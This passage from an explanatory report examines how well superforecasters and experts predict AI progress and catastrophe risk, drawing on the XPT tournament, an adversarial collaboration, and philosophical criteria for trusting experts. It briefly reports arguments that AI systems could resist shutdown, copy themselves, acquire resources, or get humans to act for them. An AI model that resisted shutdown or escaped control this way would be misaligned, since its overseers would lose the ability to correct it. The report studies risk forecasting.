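| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
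| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group's median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The group also underestimated revenue by nearly half, although it was probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other group. It overestimated public concern, as *AI 2027* did.

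These forecasts look much better than the XPT's, but the comparison is unfair to superforecasters. The survey asked about a single year, and its respondents had already seen what recent models could do. The XPT's forecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT came out and had to forecast up to three years ahead. Nobody has scored the two groups on the same AI questions over the same period.

### Do the habits predict accuracy on AI questions?

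None of these works reports a correlation between accuracy on AI questions and actively open-minded thinking, how often and how much people revise their forecasts, or the style of their written reasons. As of its 2026 panel report, the institute had not yet identified its most accurate forecasters but looked forward to doing so.

Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Those who expected them later did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. The survey covered only one year, so the result is weak evidence about which group is right about the long run.

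The closest thing to evidence about forecasters' habits is Epoch AI's reading of the reasons that some respondents gave. The result on RE-Bench was 1.13. People who forecast less than 0.9 tended to give little reasoning, and some said their number was a naive guess. People who forecast 1.2 or more argued that companies would train their models for such tasks. Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, the range that contained the result, relied more on past rates of improvement. On Cybench, many of those who explained their forecasts expected the test to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend, and the median forecast was 20 points too low.

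This suggests that starting from past data, as GJP's training course taught, helps on AI benchmarks too. But Epoch AI's writer reports impressions from a few dozen explanations and didn't calculate a correlation. Extending a trend failed to predict revenue, which many respondents expected to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from a corrected starting point of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, far below $30.4 billion.

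Some people made a mistake in their RE-Bench forecasts that they could have caught without knowing anything about AI. They predicted an overall score above 1.82, which is the average of the maximum scores that the survey's background information gave for the seven tasks.

A good test would need many forecasters. If the link between AOT and accuracy is as weak for AI as it was among GJP's volunteers (0.10), a study of all 169 XPT participants would miss it about three times in four. A link as strong as the one for step size (0.45) would almost certainly show up in a group that size. The institute's panel could supply the data, since its members answer repeated questions and record their reasons.

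Superforecasters' general skill seems to have carried over only partly to AI. Across all 38 XPT questions, superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Superforecasters also kept up with specialists across many technical subjects, even though they had been chosen for their skill at other questions. But on AI they had no advantage over the specialists, and they gave the actual outcomes less than half the probability that specialists did. A novice who wants to know what AI will be able to do next year therefore has no good reason to prefer a superforecaster to a specialist, and does better to combine forecasts from both.

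The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but a no will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought a no was very likely.

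## Do accurate, open-minded forecasters agree about AI catastrophe?

XPT participants also made forecasts that nobody can score yet, including the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. Researchers can therefore compare participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their views on AI risk.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT's organizers therefore rewarded participants both for accurate forecasts and for writing reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some bonuses also depended on how well people predicted the other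 participants' forecasts. The organizers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who ranged from published AI researchers to people studying existential risk at think tanks. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, debated them in teams, and toward the end read what other teams had written.

The table shows the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, and the others from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

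| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The AI rows show the views of AI experts, and the other two rows show those of experts in all fields. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. In percentage points, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

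Estimates of such small probabilities depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought that this affected the tournament less, because most experts already had a considered view and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody has checked. In a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

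### Why the debate changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants and even though people were paid for persuading others. This could mean the participants were closed-minded, but open-minded people can also fail to reach agreement.

Suppose a superforecaster puts the probability of extinction at 0.38% and an expert puts it at 3%. Both hear a new argument and think it should double the odds. The superforecaster moves to 0.76% and the expert to 5.8%. Both have updated correctly given their starting estimates and their view of the argument, but the gap between them has grown from 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points. People who start from different estimates converge only if they find evidence that should move one of them more than the other.

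People also have no reason to change their forecasts when they hear an argument they already know. Many of the experts had worked on these risks for years, so they may have known the arguments already. The superforecasters may have heard weak versions of them. Peter McCluskey, a participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, says he was unprepared in 2022 to explain why he thought AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed.

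Other participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one says that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubts that comment threads suited such complex topics. A third suspects that strong team identities made people stubborn, which would mean they weren't open-minded enough after all.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas and so more willing to accept arguments for AI risk. The institute did not test this, but if it is true, openness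 would raise estimates of the risk whether or not the arguments were good.

### Did the accurate forecasters give different estimates?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 short-run questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had forecast well up to mid-2025 were therefore not clearly more or less worried about AI than people who had forecast badly.

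The sample was large enough to rule out a strong link between accuracy and risk estimates. If the analysis covered all 169 people and found a correlation of zero, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.15 and 0.15. At 0.15, the more accurate of two random participants would give the higher risk estimate 55% of the time.

However, 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, and not everyone answered all of them. The earlier calculation for the GJP gave a reliability of 0.35 for a score based on ten questions. If the XPT scores had the same reliability, a correlation of 0.15 with measured accuracy would correspond to 0.25 with true skill, and the 55% would become 58%. So the result is consistent with skilled forecasters tending to be modestly more worried than others, or modestly less.

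Opposite results on different subjects could also have canceled each other out. The AI outcomes favored people who had expected fast progress, while the hydrogen and carbon capture outcomes favored those who had expected slow progress. If people who expect fast technological progress also worry more about AI, they would have done better on the AI questions and worse on the hydrogen and carbon capture questions. A correlation using only the AI questions might then be positive, but it would be based on a few closely related outcomes.

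A zero correlation also doesn't show that skill is useless for judging long-run risk. Suppose the best estimate is 3%, and that skilled forecasters give between 2% and 4% while unskilled ones give anything from 0.1% to 30%. If the unskilled are as likely to be too low as too high, accuracy could have no correlation with the estimates even though skilled forecasters tend to be much closer to 3%. Researchers could detect this by checking whether accurate forecasters agree with each other more than inaccurate ones do. The institute's summary compares the median estimates of four groups, from least to most accurate, but medians don't show how widely the members of each group disagree.

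A reader who commented on the 2023 announcement pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety, the Metaculus crowd and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all done well in contests run by the writer Scott Alexander, and that all gave AI catastrophe a higher probability than the average superforecaster did. He acknowledged that three examples are few, that he shares their concern, and that belonging to the same community could explain both why they hold their views and why he noticed them. Still, the examples show that forecasters with a good short-run record can also give a high estimate.

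### People who predicted others' forecasts

An earlier analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute seemed to favor low estimates. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute calls this skill intersubjective accuracy and is testing whether it is an early sign of reliable long-range judgment.

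Predicting others well takes some real knowledge. A forecaster has to understand the arguments that other people find convincing, including those she rejects.

But people tend to use their own opinion as a guide to what others think, so the measure may reward those who already agree with the majority. Suppose the median participant puts the risk at 1%. Someone who also believes 1%, and assumes others agree, predicts the median perfectly. A participant who believes 20% may realize that her view is unusually high and predict 5%, which is still five times too high. She gets the worse score even if 20% is the better estimate of the risk.

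Superforecasters outnumbered experts and dropped out at a lower rate, so the typical forecast was closer to theirs. In a tournament made up mostly of worried experts, scoring people by their closeness to the typical forecast might have favored high estimates. GJP's proxy scores also rewarded closeness to the crowd, but researchers could check those scores against later events, which nobody can do for extinction. The later comparison with real outcomes is imprecise, but it measures accuracy more directly, and the less worried participants showed no advantage in it.

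### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the two sides had not talked enough. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, under neutral moderators, to state each other's views fairly and agree on evidence that would change their minds.

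The 22 participants formed two groups of eleven. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the concerned group, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. This group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well and were expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Several of them also had strong public records on short-run questions, so the skeptics were not the only good forecasters.

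Existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. This is much narrower than the XPT's definition of a catastrophe.

The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarize the other's position and look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and tested the most promising. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

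| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds, which allow for the different starting points. On that scale, the skeptics moved by 0.18 and the concerned group by 0.29.

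Even this overstates the effect of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk was getting from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Only one said he had learned something about past extinctions. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one changed only because of an initial typing error.

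The two sides don't seem to disagree mainly because they misunderstand each other. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants could explain why extinction might require many unlikely steps, and the skeptics could explain why AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist shutdown. Seven skeptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group's understanding of their views. Some still felt misunderstood, and a summary can be correct without reflecting how convincing an argument seems to those who believe it. Rosenberg and colleagues say they have moderate evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation.

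The participants' stubbornness is also weak evidence of how stubborn people are in general. The researchers had picked them because their views were far apart, and the skeptics had already kept theirs through months of debate in the XPT. Anyone easily persuaded by the usual arguments was therefore unlikely to be in the study.

### What the two sides agreed on

Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the median skeptic giving this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They also gave similar estimates of the chance of severe harm over a long enough period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a 50% fall in population and a collapse in human well-being.

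| When one of the bad outcomes first happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The skeptics gave such an outcome a 30% chance within a thousand years and the concerned group gave it 40%, but the skeptics expected it much later. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

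The superforecasters' 0.12% risk estimate covers only extinction or near-permanent collapse before 2100, so a novice who hears it could get the wrong idea of their views. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic said 1%, about eight times as much, and the median concerned participant said 32%. Several skeptics also considered a 1% risk of this kind high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity.

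### Where the disagreement lies

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, events before 2030 should narrow their disagreement. The researchers looked for events that would do so and found few. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

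Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants, called Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, starts with a 0.20% chance of AI catastrophe. He would move to 0.22% if such a finding appeared and stay at about 0.20% otherwise. Yael, who is concerned, starts at 22.9% and would rise to 30.5% with the finding or fall to 19.4% without it. Their gap would therefore widen to about 30 points or narrow to about 19. Both participants consider the finding fairly unlikely, so on average the gap shrinks, but only by about one point from almost 23.

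The typical skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they give the finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected agreement comes from the concerned group worrying less if nothing happens.

According to the researchers, the groups disagree most about how soon to expect AI that is far more capable than people, how likely AI is to acquire goals that would lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Some skeptics expected AI to need people for a long tail of difficult tasks and to lack physical abilities for decades. Concerned participants replied that an AI could work through computer systems or get humans to act for it.

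Both sides argued from the number of steps. Skeptics said extinction would require many things to go wrong. If it requires six steps and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction is 1.6%, but at 80% per step it is 26%. Yael argued that survival also requires many things to go right. If five things must go right and each has a 95% chance, the chance that at least one fails is 23%. The result depends on the probability of each step and on which outcome is broken into steps, so counting steps doesn't resolve the disagreement.

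These estimates reflected more basic disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Karger suggests that a general belief about how fragile the world is could explain this.

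Both groups could follow the technical debate but, like novices, they also relied partly on people whose judgment they trusted. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, a far larger change than eight weeks of argument produced.

Personality might matter as well. The skeptics spent more time on each question and met deadlines more often, so the researchers suspect they were more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was higher in openness to experience, which includes curiosity about new ideas. Neither trait would help a novice much in deciding whom to trust, because conscientious people in GJP were if anything slightly less accurate, and openness to experience isn't the same as actively open-minded thinking.

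### Do the markers favor the skeptics?

Some markers of good forecasting may favor people who doubt AI catastrophe, whether or not they are right. In the Good Judgment Project (GJP), the status quo held on most questions where change was possible, so some of the habits that correlated with accuracy there may be habits of people who expect little change.

Human extinction has never happened, so a forecaster who starts from past frequencies and departs from them only a little will give it a low probability. She would do this whether AI is harmless or dangerous in a way that isn't yet visible, so her low estimate can't help a novice tell which is true.

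Defenders of base rates can reasonably reply that a low starting estimate is based on experience, even if it favors one side. Starting from past frequencies has done well against other methods. GJP's training course, which taught people to do this, improved their accuracy, and individual XPT forecasters failed to beat a rule of always predicting no change. Most of the upheavals that people predict don't happen, so a forecaster needs a reason to treat her own subject as an exception.

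This justifies starting low, but a novice can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose she starts at 1% because predicted disasters rarely happen. She then notices that the skeptics reason from base rates, decides they are the better forecasters, and lowers her estimate again. If the skeptics' estimate is based on the same history, she has learned nothing new from it. She should lower hers further only if they know something about AI, or about past cases, that she had not considered.

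The concerned participants also used comparison classes, but they chose the species that died out after humans arrived and the steady growth in the computing power used for AI. One of them lowered his estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out, as GJP's trainers would have wanted. Another argued that if different comparison classes give very different starting points, nobody should begin with extreme confidence.

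The choice of reference class can matter more than the decision to use one. The table gives three rough calculations. The first two use the rule from the missile example, adding one imaginary case of each kind. The inputs are made up, except for humanity's age of roughly 300,000 years.

| Comparison class | Calculation | Chance of extinction this century |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 centuries of human existence, none with an extinction | 1 ÷ 3,002 | 0.03% |
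| 20 past claims that a new technology would destroy humanity, none of them correct | 1 ÷ 22 | 4.5% |
| Species that met a much more capable one, a third of which died out, with a 60% chance that AI becomes that capable this century | 0.6 × 1/3 | 20% |

All three forecasters start from past cases, and a program that only detects comparison classes could score all three highly. Yet the highest estimate is about 600 times the lowest.

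Each class has a weakness. None of the 3,000 centuries had advanced AI, and anyone looking back will find that their species has survived, however unlikely that was. Twenty false alarms are too few to show that the risk is much below 5%, and the technologies involved may have little in common with AI. The animals that humans wiped out did not design or test humans and could not switch them off. A forecaster who considers all three classes and explains how she weights them is using the habit well, but she could still end up near either camp.

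Forecasters can also use the past by extending trends, and for AI this can lead them to predict large changes rather than the status quo, without assuming that anything unusual will happen. They need only expect computing power to keep growing at its recent rate. The skeptics and the concerned participants can therefore both claim to follow the past, because the skeptics look at how rarely the world has been transformed and the concerned participants look at how fast AI has been improving.

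Other markers seem less biased toward one side. A forecaster can weigh objections, or state an opponent's argument correctly, whether her estimate is 0.1% or 20%. But both groups in the adversarial collaboration did this well, so it wouldn't have helped a novice choose between them.

Researchers could test whether the skeptics are right to distrust long theoretical arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to study whether trust in such arguments correlates with forecasting accuracy, and whether people differ in the same way in other debates. If researchers used debates whose outcomes are already known, including some in which the world did change, they could test this without first assuming who is right about AI.

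## How much can a novice learn from these habits in public experts?

A novice usually knows the experts on AI catastrophe from interviews and articles, not from a database of their forecasts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a novice can sometimes have good grounds for believing one expert over a rival, even if she can't judge the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use, though he doesn't claim the list is complete. The right-hand column applies them to AI catastrophe.

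| Evidence | What the novice can do | Difficulty with AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See who answers whose objections | She can't check most of the premises |
| Agreement from other experts | Count who is on each side | Experts disagree, and they influence each other |
| Appraisals by third parties, including credentials | Compare degrees, posts and prizes | Both sides have eminent members |
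| Interests and biases | Ask who gains from each answer | AI companies may gain from reassurance, and groups that study the danger may gain from alarm |
| Track records | Check earlier predictions | Nobody has a record on catastrophe |

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. He gives the example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. A novice can't check it today, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can see whether it was right. If someone's predictions like this keep coming true, a novice who doesn't understand the method can still infer that the person has special knowledge. Novices can use this test for predictions about next year's AI systems, but not for predictions of extinction by 2100.

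Most habits of good forecasters belong with the first kind of evidence, arguments. Goldman distinguishes two ways a novice can learn from an argument. She can become convinced that the premises are true and support the conclusion, which is rarely possible on a technical subject, or she can watch how the experts argue and infer which of them knows more. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct. Goldman considers quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign because a skilled debater can learn to give them.

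### Does the expert respond to objections?

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) proposes criteria for judging experts that anyone with a high school education and web access could apply. The criteria are expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility, which means how well experts respond to evidence and arguments against their views. Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople to leaders of the field, and gives much more weight to scientists who actively publish on the question. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest and quoting opponents out of context.

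Epistemic responsibility is the criterion closest to open-minded thinking. Anderson illustrates it with someone who denies evolution and claims there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from four-legged land animals to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. Even a listener who knows no biology can notice that the denier ignored the answer.

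The test can identify an expert who ignores objections, but it can't distinguish between two experts who both answer them. If the denier in Anderson's example had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but his reply would have had the form of a rational answer. The language model's scores for GJP rationales had a similar weakness.

Anderson applies the criteria to climate change, where they work well. In one survey she cites, 97% of climatologists who actively publish on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She advises accepting a consensus of trustworthy experts once one exists, and suspending judgment until then.

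Experts don't agree on how large the risk of AI catastrophe is, so by Anderson's rule a novice should suspend judgment. This is reasonable for deciding whether to believe that a catastrophe will happen. But someone who votes on AI regulation or chooses a career in AI safety has to act as if the risk were large or small, so she needs a rough probability before the experts agree.

The best argument for judging experts by their thinking habits is that a novice who can't compare their track records will rely on some other cue, and the most tempting ones are poor. GJP volunteers who rated themselves as experts were no more accurate than others, and Tetlock's more famous experts were more overconfident. Credentials don't help her choose between two professors. Several thinking habits have a measured link with accuracy, and she can look for them now instead of waiting decades for an outcome. Atanasov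 and colleagues suggest that people seeking advice could use patterns of belief revision in this way.

This argument succeeds only if the novice can see the habit and judge it correctly, and if the habit still correlates with accuracy among the experts she is comparing.

### What the public can see

Unlike GJP's researchers, who had every forecast and the volunteers' questionnaires, a novice has only the statements that an expert chose to make and a journalist chose to print. The questions behind those statements often differ slightly from one interview to the next.

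An expert who makes many small revisions can seem to have made one large one if some of her forecasts are not published. Suppose she privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then 12%, 15%, 13%, 17% and 22%. Her five revisions average 3.2 percentage points, like those of GJP's best forecasters. If newspapers print only her first and last numbers, readers see a single jump of 12 points.

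Experts also decide which changes to announce. John et al. (2019) propose that people refuse to back down partly because changing one's mind in public is embarrassing. If so, an expert's published views will change less often than her private ones. An expert may also announce a change of mind because it makes a good story, and presenting herself as a former skeptic can make her more persuasive.

Journalists decide which experts the public hears from, and they could reduce some of these problems by asking those experts for probabilities with dates attached and for their earlier estimates. Reuters Institute (2026) includes Anderson's criteria in a discussion of whom journalists should trust.

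### Can laypeople judge the habits?

Laypeople can notice some signs of open-minded thinking. Baron (2019) asked 100 adults how much they would trust the sources of short statements, only some of which showed that the source had considered alternatives. In related studies, people who endorsed the standards of actively open-minded thinking responded more to such differences in wording. But noticing a qualified statement is easier than judging whether an expert has dealt fairly with the best objection. The GJP forecasters who rated each other's rationales mostly rewarded length, although they knew more about forecasting than most readers do.

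Laypeople's values also affect whom they consider an expert. Anderson describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. They varied whether an author described global warming as a high or a low risk. The table shows how many participants agreed that the author was trustworthy and knowledgeable.

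| Participants' values | Author says the risk is high | Author says the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 23% | 86% |

The credentials were equally strong in both cases, so the differences come from whether the author's conclusion matched the participant's values. A novice who already fears AI, or distrusts people who fear it, may judge open-mindedness in the same way, and will probably find an expert's reasoning careful when she likes its conclusion.

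First impressions can last for a similar reason. In a study of how people judge financial advisers over time, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found that almost two-thirds of participants made choices consistent with a model in which people treat unclear advice as confirming their existing opinion of the adviser. Most public statements about AI catastrophe are unclear in this sense, because there is no outcome to check them against. Someone who admired an expert's first interview may therefore count later ones in the expert's favor.

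Listeners may also punish a change of mind. Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky* describes 15 studies, with 5,552 participants in total, of reactions to leaders who changed a moral position. The researchers conclude that laypeople expect moral views to stay the same over time. When they looked for ways to soften the reaction, their only promising result was that leaders who cited a transforming personal experience or blamed outside circumstances seemed braver, but no less hypocritical.

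Listeners may be more forgiving when an expert raises a probability from 10% to 15% than when an expert changes a moral view. But many people discuss AI catastrophe in moral terms, and an expert who has called a technology an outrage against future generations would find it hard to say later that the danger has halved.

Novices who penalize experts for changing their minds can end up trusting the wrong one. A well-informed expert often learns more over time and so has more reason to abandon an early view. A poorly informed expert may repeat an early claim in the hope of looking right all along. Listeners who value consistency then reward the poorly informed expert for gambling on that claim.

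### How much information is lost?

In the Good Judgment Project, how often forecasters revised their forecasts and how often they used comparison classes each correlated with accuracy at 0.32. By the rough conversion used throughout this report, choosing whichever of two forecasters has more of either habit identifies the more accurate one about 60% of the time. The problems described above would lower that figure.

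Public experts may differ less from each other in a habit than tournament entrants do. Professors who write for the public nearly all cite evidence and admit some uncertainty, for example. When people hardly differ in a habit, other things such as knowledge and luck decide who is more accurate, and the correlation shrinks. Statisticians call this range restriction. If u is the standard deviation of the habit among public experts divided by that among entrants, the new correlation is

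ur ÷ √(1 − r² + u²r²)

This assumes that the habit has the same effect on accuracy in both groups, and that everything else that affects accuracy varies equally in both.

Nobody has measured how much public experts vary compared with entrants. If they vary half as much (u = 0.5), the correlation falls from 0.32 to 0.16 ÷ √(1 − 0.1024 + 0.0256), or about 0.17, and the novice's chance falls to 55%.

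She also has to rate the habit herself. Suppose her ratings have a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of their variation reflects real differences and half is random error. This assumption is based on two GJP raters who scored the same rationales for usefulness. They agreed at 0.33, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of two such raters would have a reliability of 0.5. Random error multiplies the correlation by the square root of the reliability, so 0.17 becomes 0.12. The novice would then pick the better forecaster about 54% of the time.

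The table varies both assumptions. A reliability of 1 means she judges the habit perfectly, and 0.33 is the reliability of a single GJP rater.

| Spread of the habit among public experts, compared with entrants | Reliability 1 | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as large | 65% | 60% | 58% |
| Equal | 60% | 57% | 56% |
| Three-quarters as large | 58% | 56% | 55% |
| Half as large | 55% | 54% | 53% |
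| A quarter as large | 53% | 52% | 52% |

Public experts could also vary more in these habits than GJP entrants, as the top row assumes. GJP attracted people who enjoy careful forecasting, while the media also attract people with one big idea. If the spread is 50% larger, the novice's chance returns to 60%, even when the ratings have a reliability of only 0.5. A novice may therefore learn more from comparing a careful scholar with a television pundit than from comparing two scholars.

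The results could be worse than the table suggests, because the calculation treats her errors as random, but people who reward long or agreeable texts make the same error every time. If her ratings correlated at only 0.3 with the real habit, her chance in the case of half the spread would be 52%, however consistent the ratings were.

The starting correlation could also be too high for public experts. Among the paid workers in the 2019 tournament, Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between accuracy and the use of comparison classes. Starting from 0.18 and keeping both original assumptions gives 52%. The link may be weaker still among experts who gain from appearing thoughtful. No study has measured any of these correlations for long-run forecasts of AI catastrophe, and some markers may favor skeptics there whether or not they are right.

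### Why ten experts may count as one

Goldman shows that counting how many people agree with each of two experts can be no help to a novice deciding which one to trust. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is.

His proof uses Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim, X the first expert and Y another who agrees with him. Their combined evidence multiplies the odds of H by

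[P(X believes H if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X if H is false)]

Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. X's belief in H multiplies the odds of H by four, so a novice who started at 50% moves to 80%. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the value of that agreement depends on how Y reached it.

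| How Y reaches an opinion | Chance of agreeing with X if H is true | Chance if H is false | Novice's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually follows X | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Checks X's reasons and sometimes finds the mistake | 90% | 45% | 89% |
| Works independently, as reliably as X | 80% | 20% | 94% |

If one expert, Y, is as likely to agree with another, X, when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement gives a novice no further reason to believe X. This is true even if Y doesn't follow X blindly. Y's agreement does count if he heard the claim from X but tested it himself. Some philosophers would let novices assume that experts are independent unless they have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field often learn from the same teachers and colleagues.

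Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general, and he objects that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can provide evidence through their choice of leader. Suppose a novice thinks a leader is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a fraud, who is right half the time. She should expect him to be right 70% of the time. If she learns that his followers chose him after checking his past predictions, she might become 80% sure that he is a real expert, and should then expect him to be right 82% of the time. More followers who chose him only because he was popular would add no evidence.

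On AI catastrophe, members of each camp have reasons to think alike. Many of the worried experts in the XPT had contact with the effective altruism movement, and many of its superforecasters had come through the same forecasting project. If n forecasters' errors all correlate at c, their average is as accurate as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c) independent forecasters. With c = 0.5, the average of ten forecasters is as accurate as that of 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 2.0. A novice therefore gains more from hearing one careful person from a different background than from hearing ninety more from the same one.

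Ten experts who read the same essays and use the same comparison class can all make the same mistake, even if each of them is open-minded.

### Is it better to use an average?

The novice could use the average or median of many forecasts instead of choosing between experts. In the XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts on the questions with known answers. If she instead picked whichever of two experts showed more of a habit that correlates with accuracy at 0.12, her choice would on average be only 0.07 standard deviations more accurate than a random expert. Even picking from ten experts this way would raise the gain to only about 0.18.

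The two methods can work together. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving more weight to people with good records made combined forecasts more accurate, and small groups chosen by past performance could beat larger ones. A habit could substitute for the record, but with a correlation of 0.12 it should change the weights only slightly. Too small a group also loses much of the benefit of averaging.

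An average depends on who takes part, especially when opinion divides into camps. Suppose every superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and every expert at 12%, roughly the medians in the XPT. The median of a mixed group would be 2% with a slight majority of superforecasters and 12% with a slight majority of experts. A mean would change more gradually, but someone would still have to decide how many people to invite from each camp.

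Averaging also leaves shared errors in place. On the XPT's AI questions, both groups expected too little progress, so no weighted average of their median forecasts could have corrected the error. Forecasters who can see each other's numbers may copy them. The paid workers in Karvetski and colleagues' study could copy in this way, and their forecasts were on average only 0.01 worse than the consensus on a scale from 0 to 1.

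Finally, an average doesn't show how much the experts disagree. A reported 6% could come from people who all believe 6%, or from a group in which most say 1% and a few say 50%. A novice deciding on precautions needs to know which, because a 50% risk would justify much stronger action. She therefore has to go back to the individual experts and their reasons.

### Two experts compared

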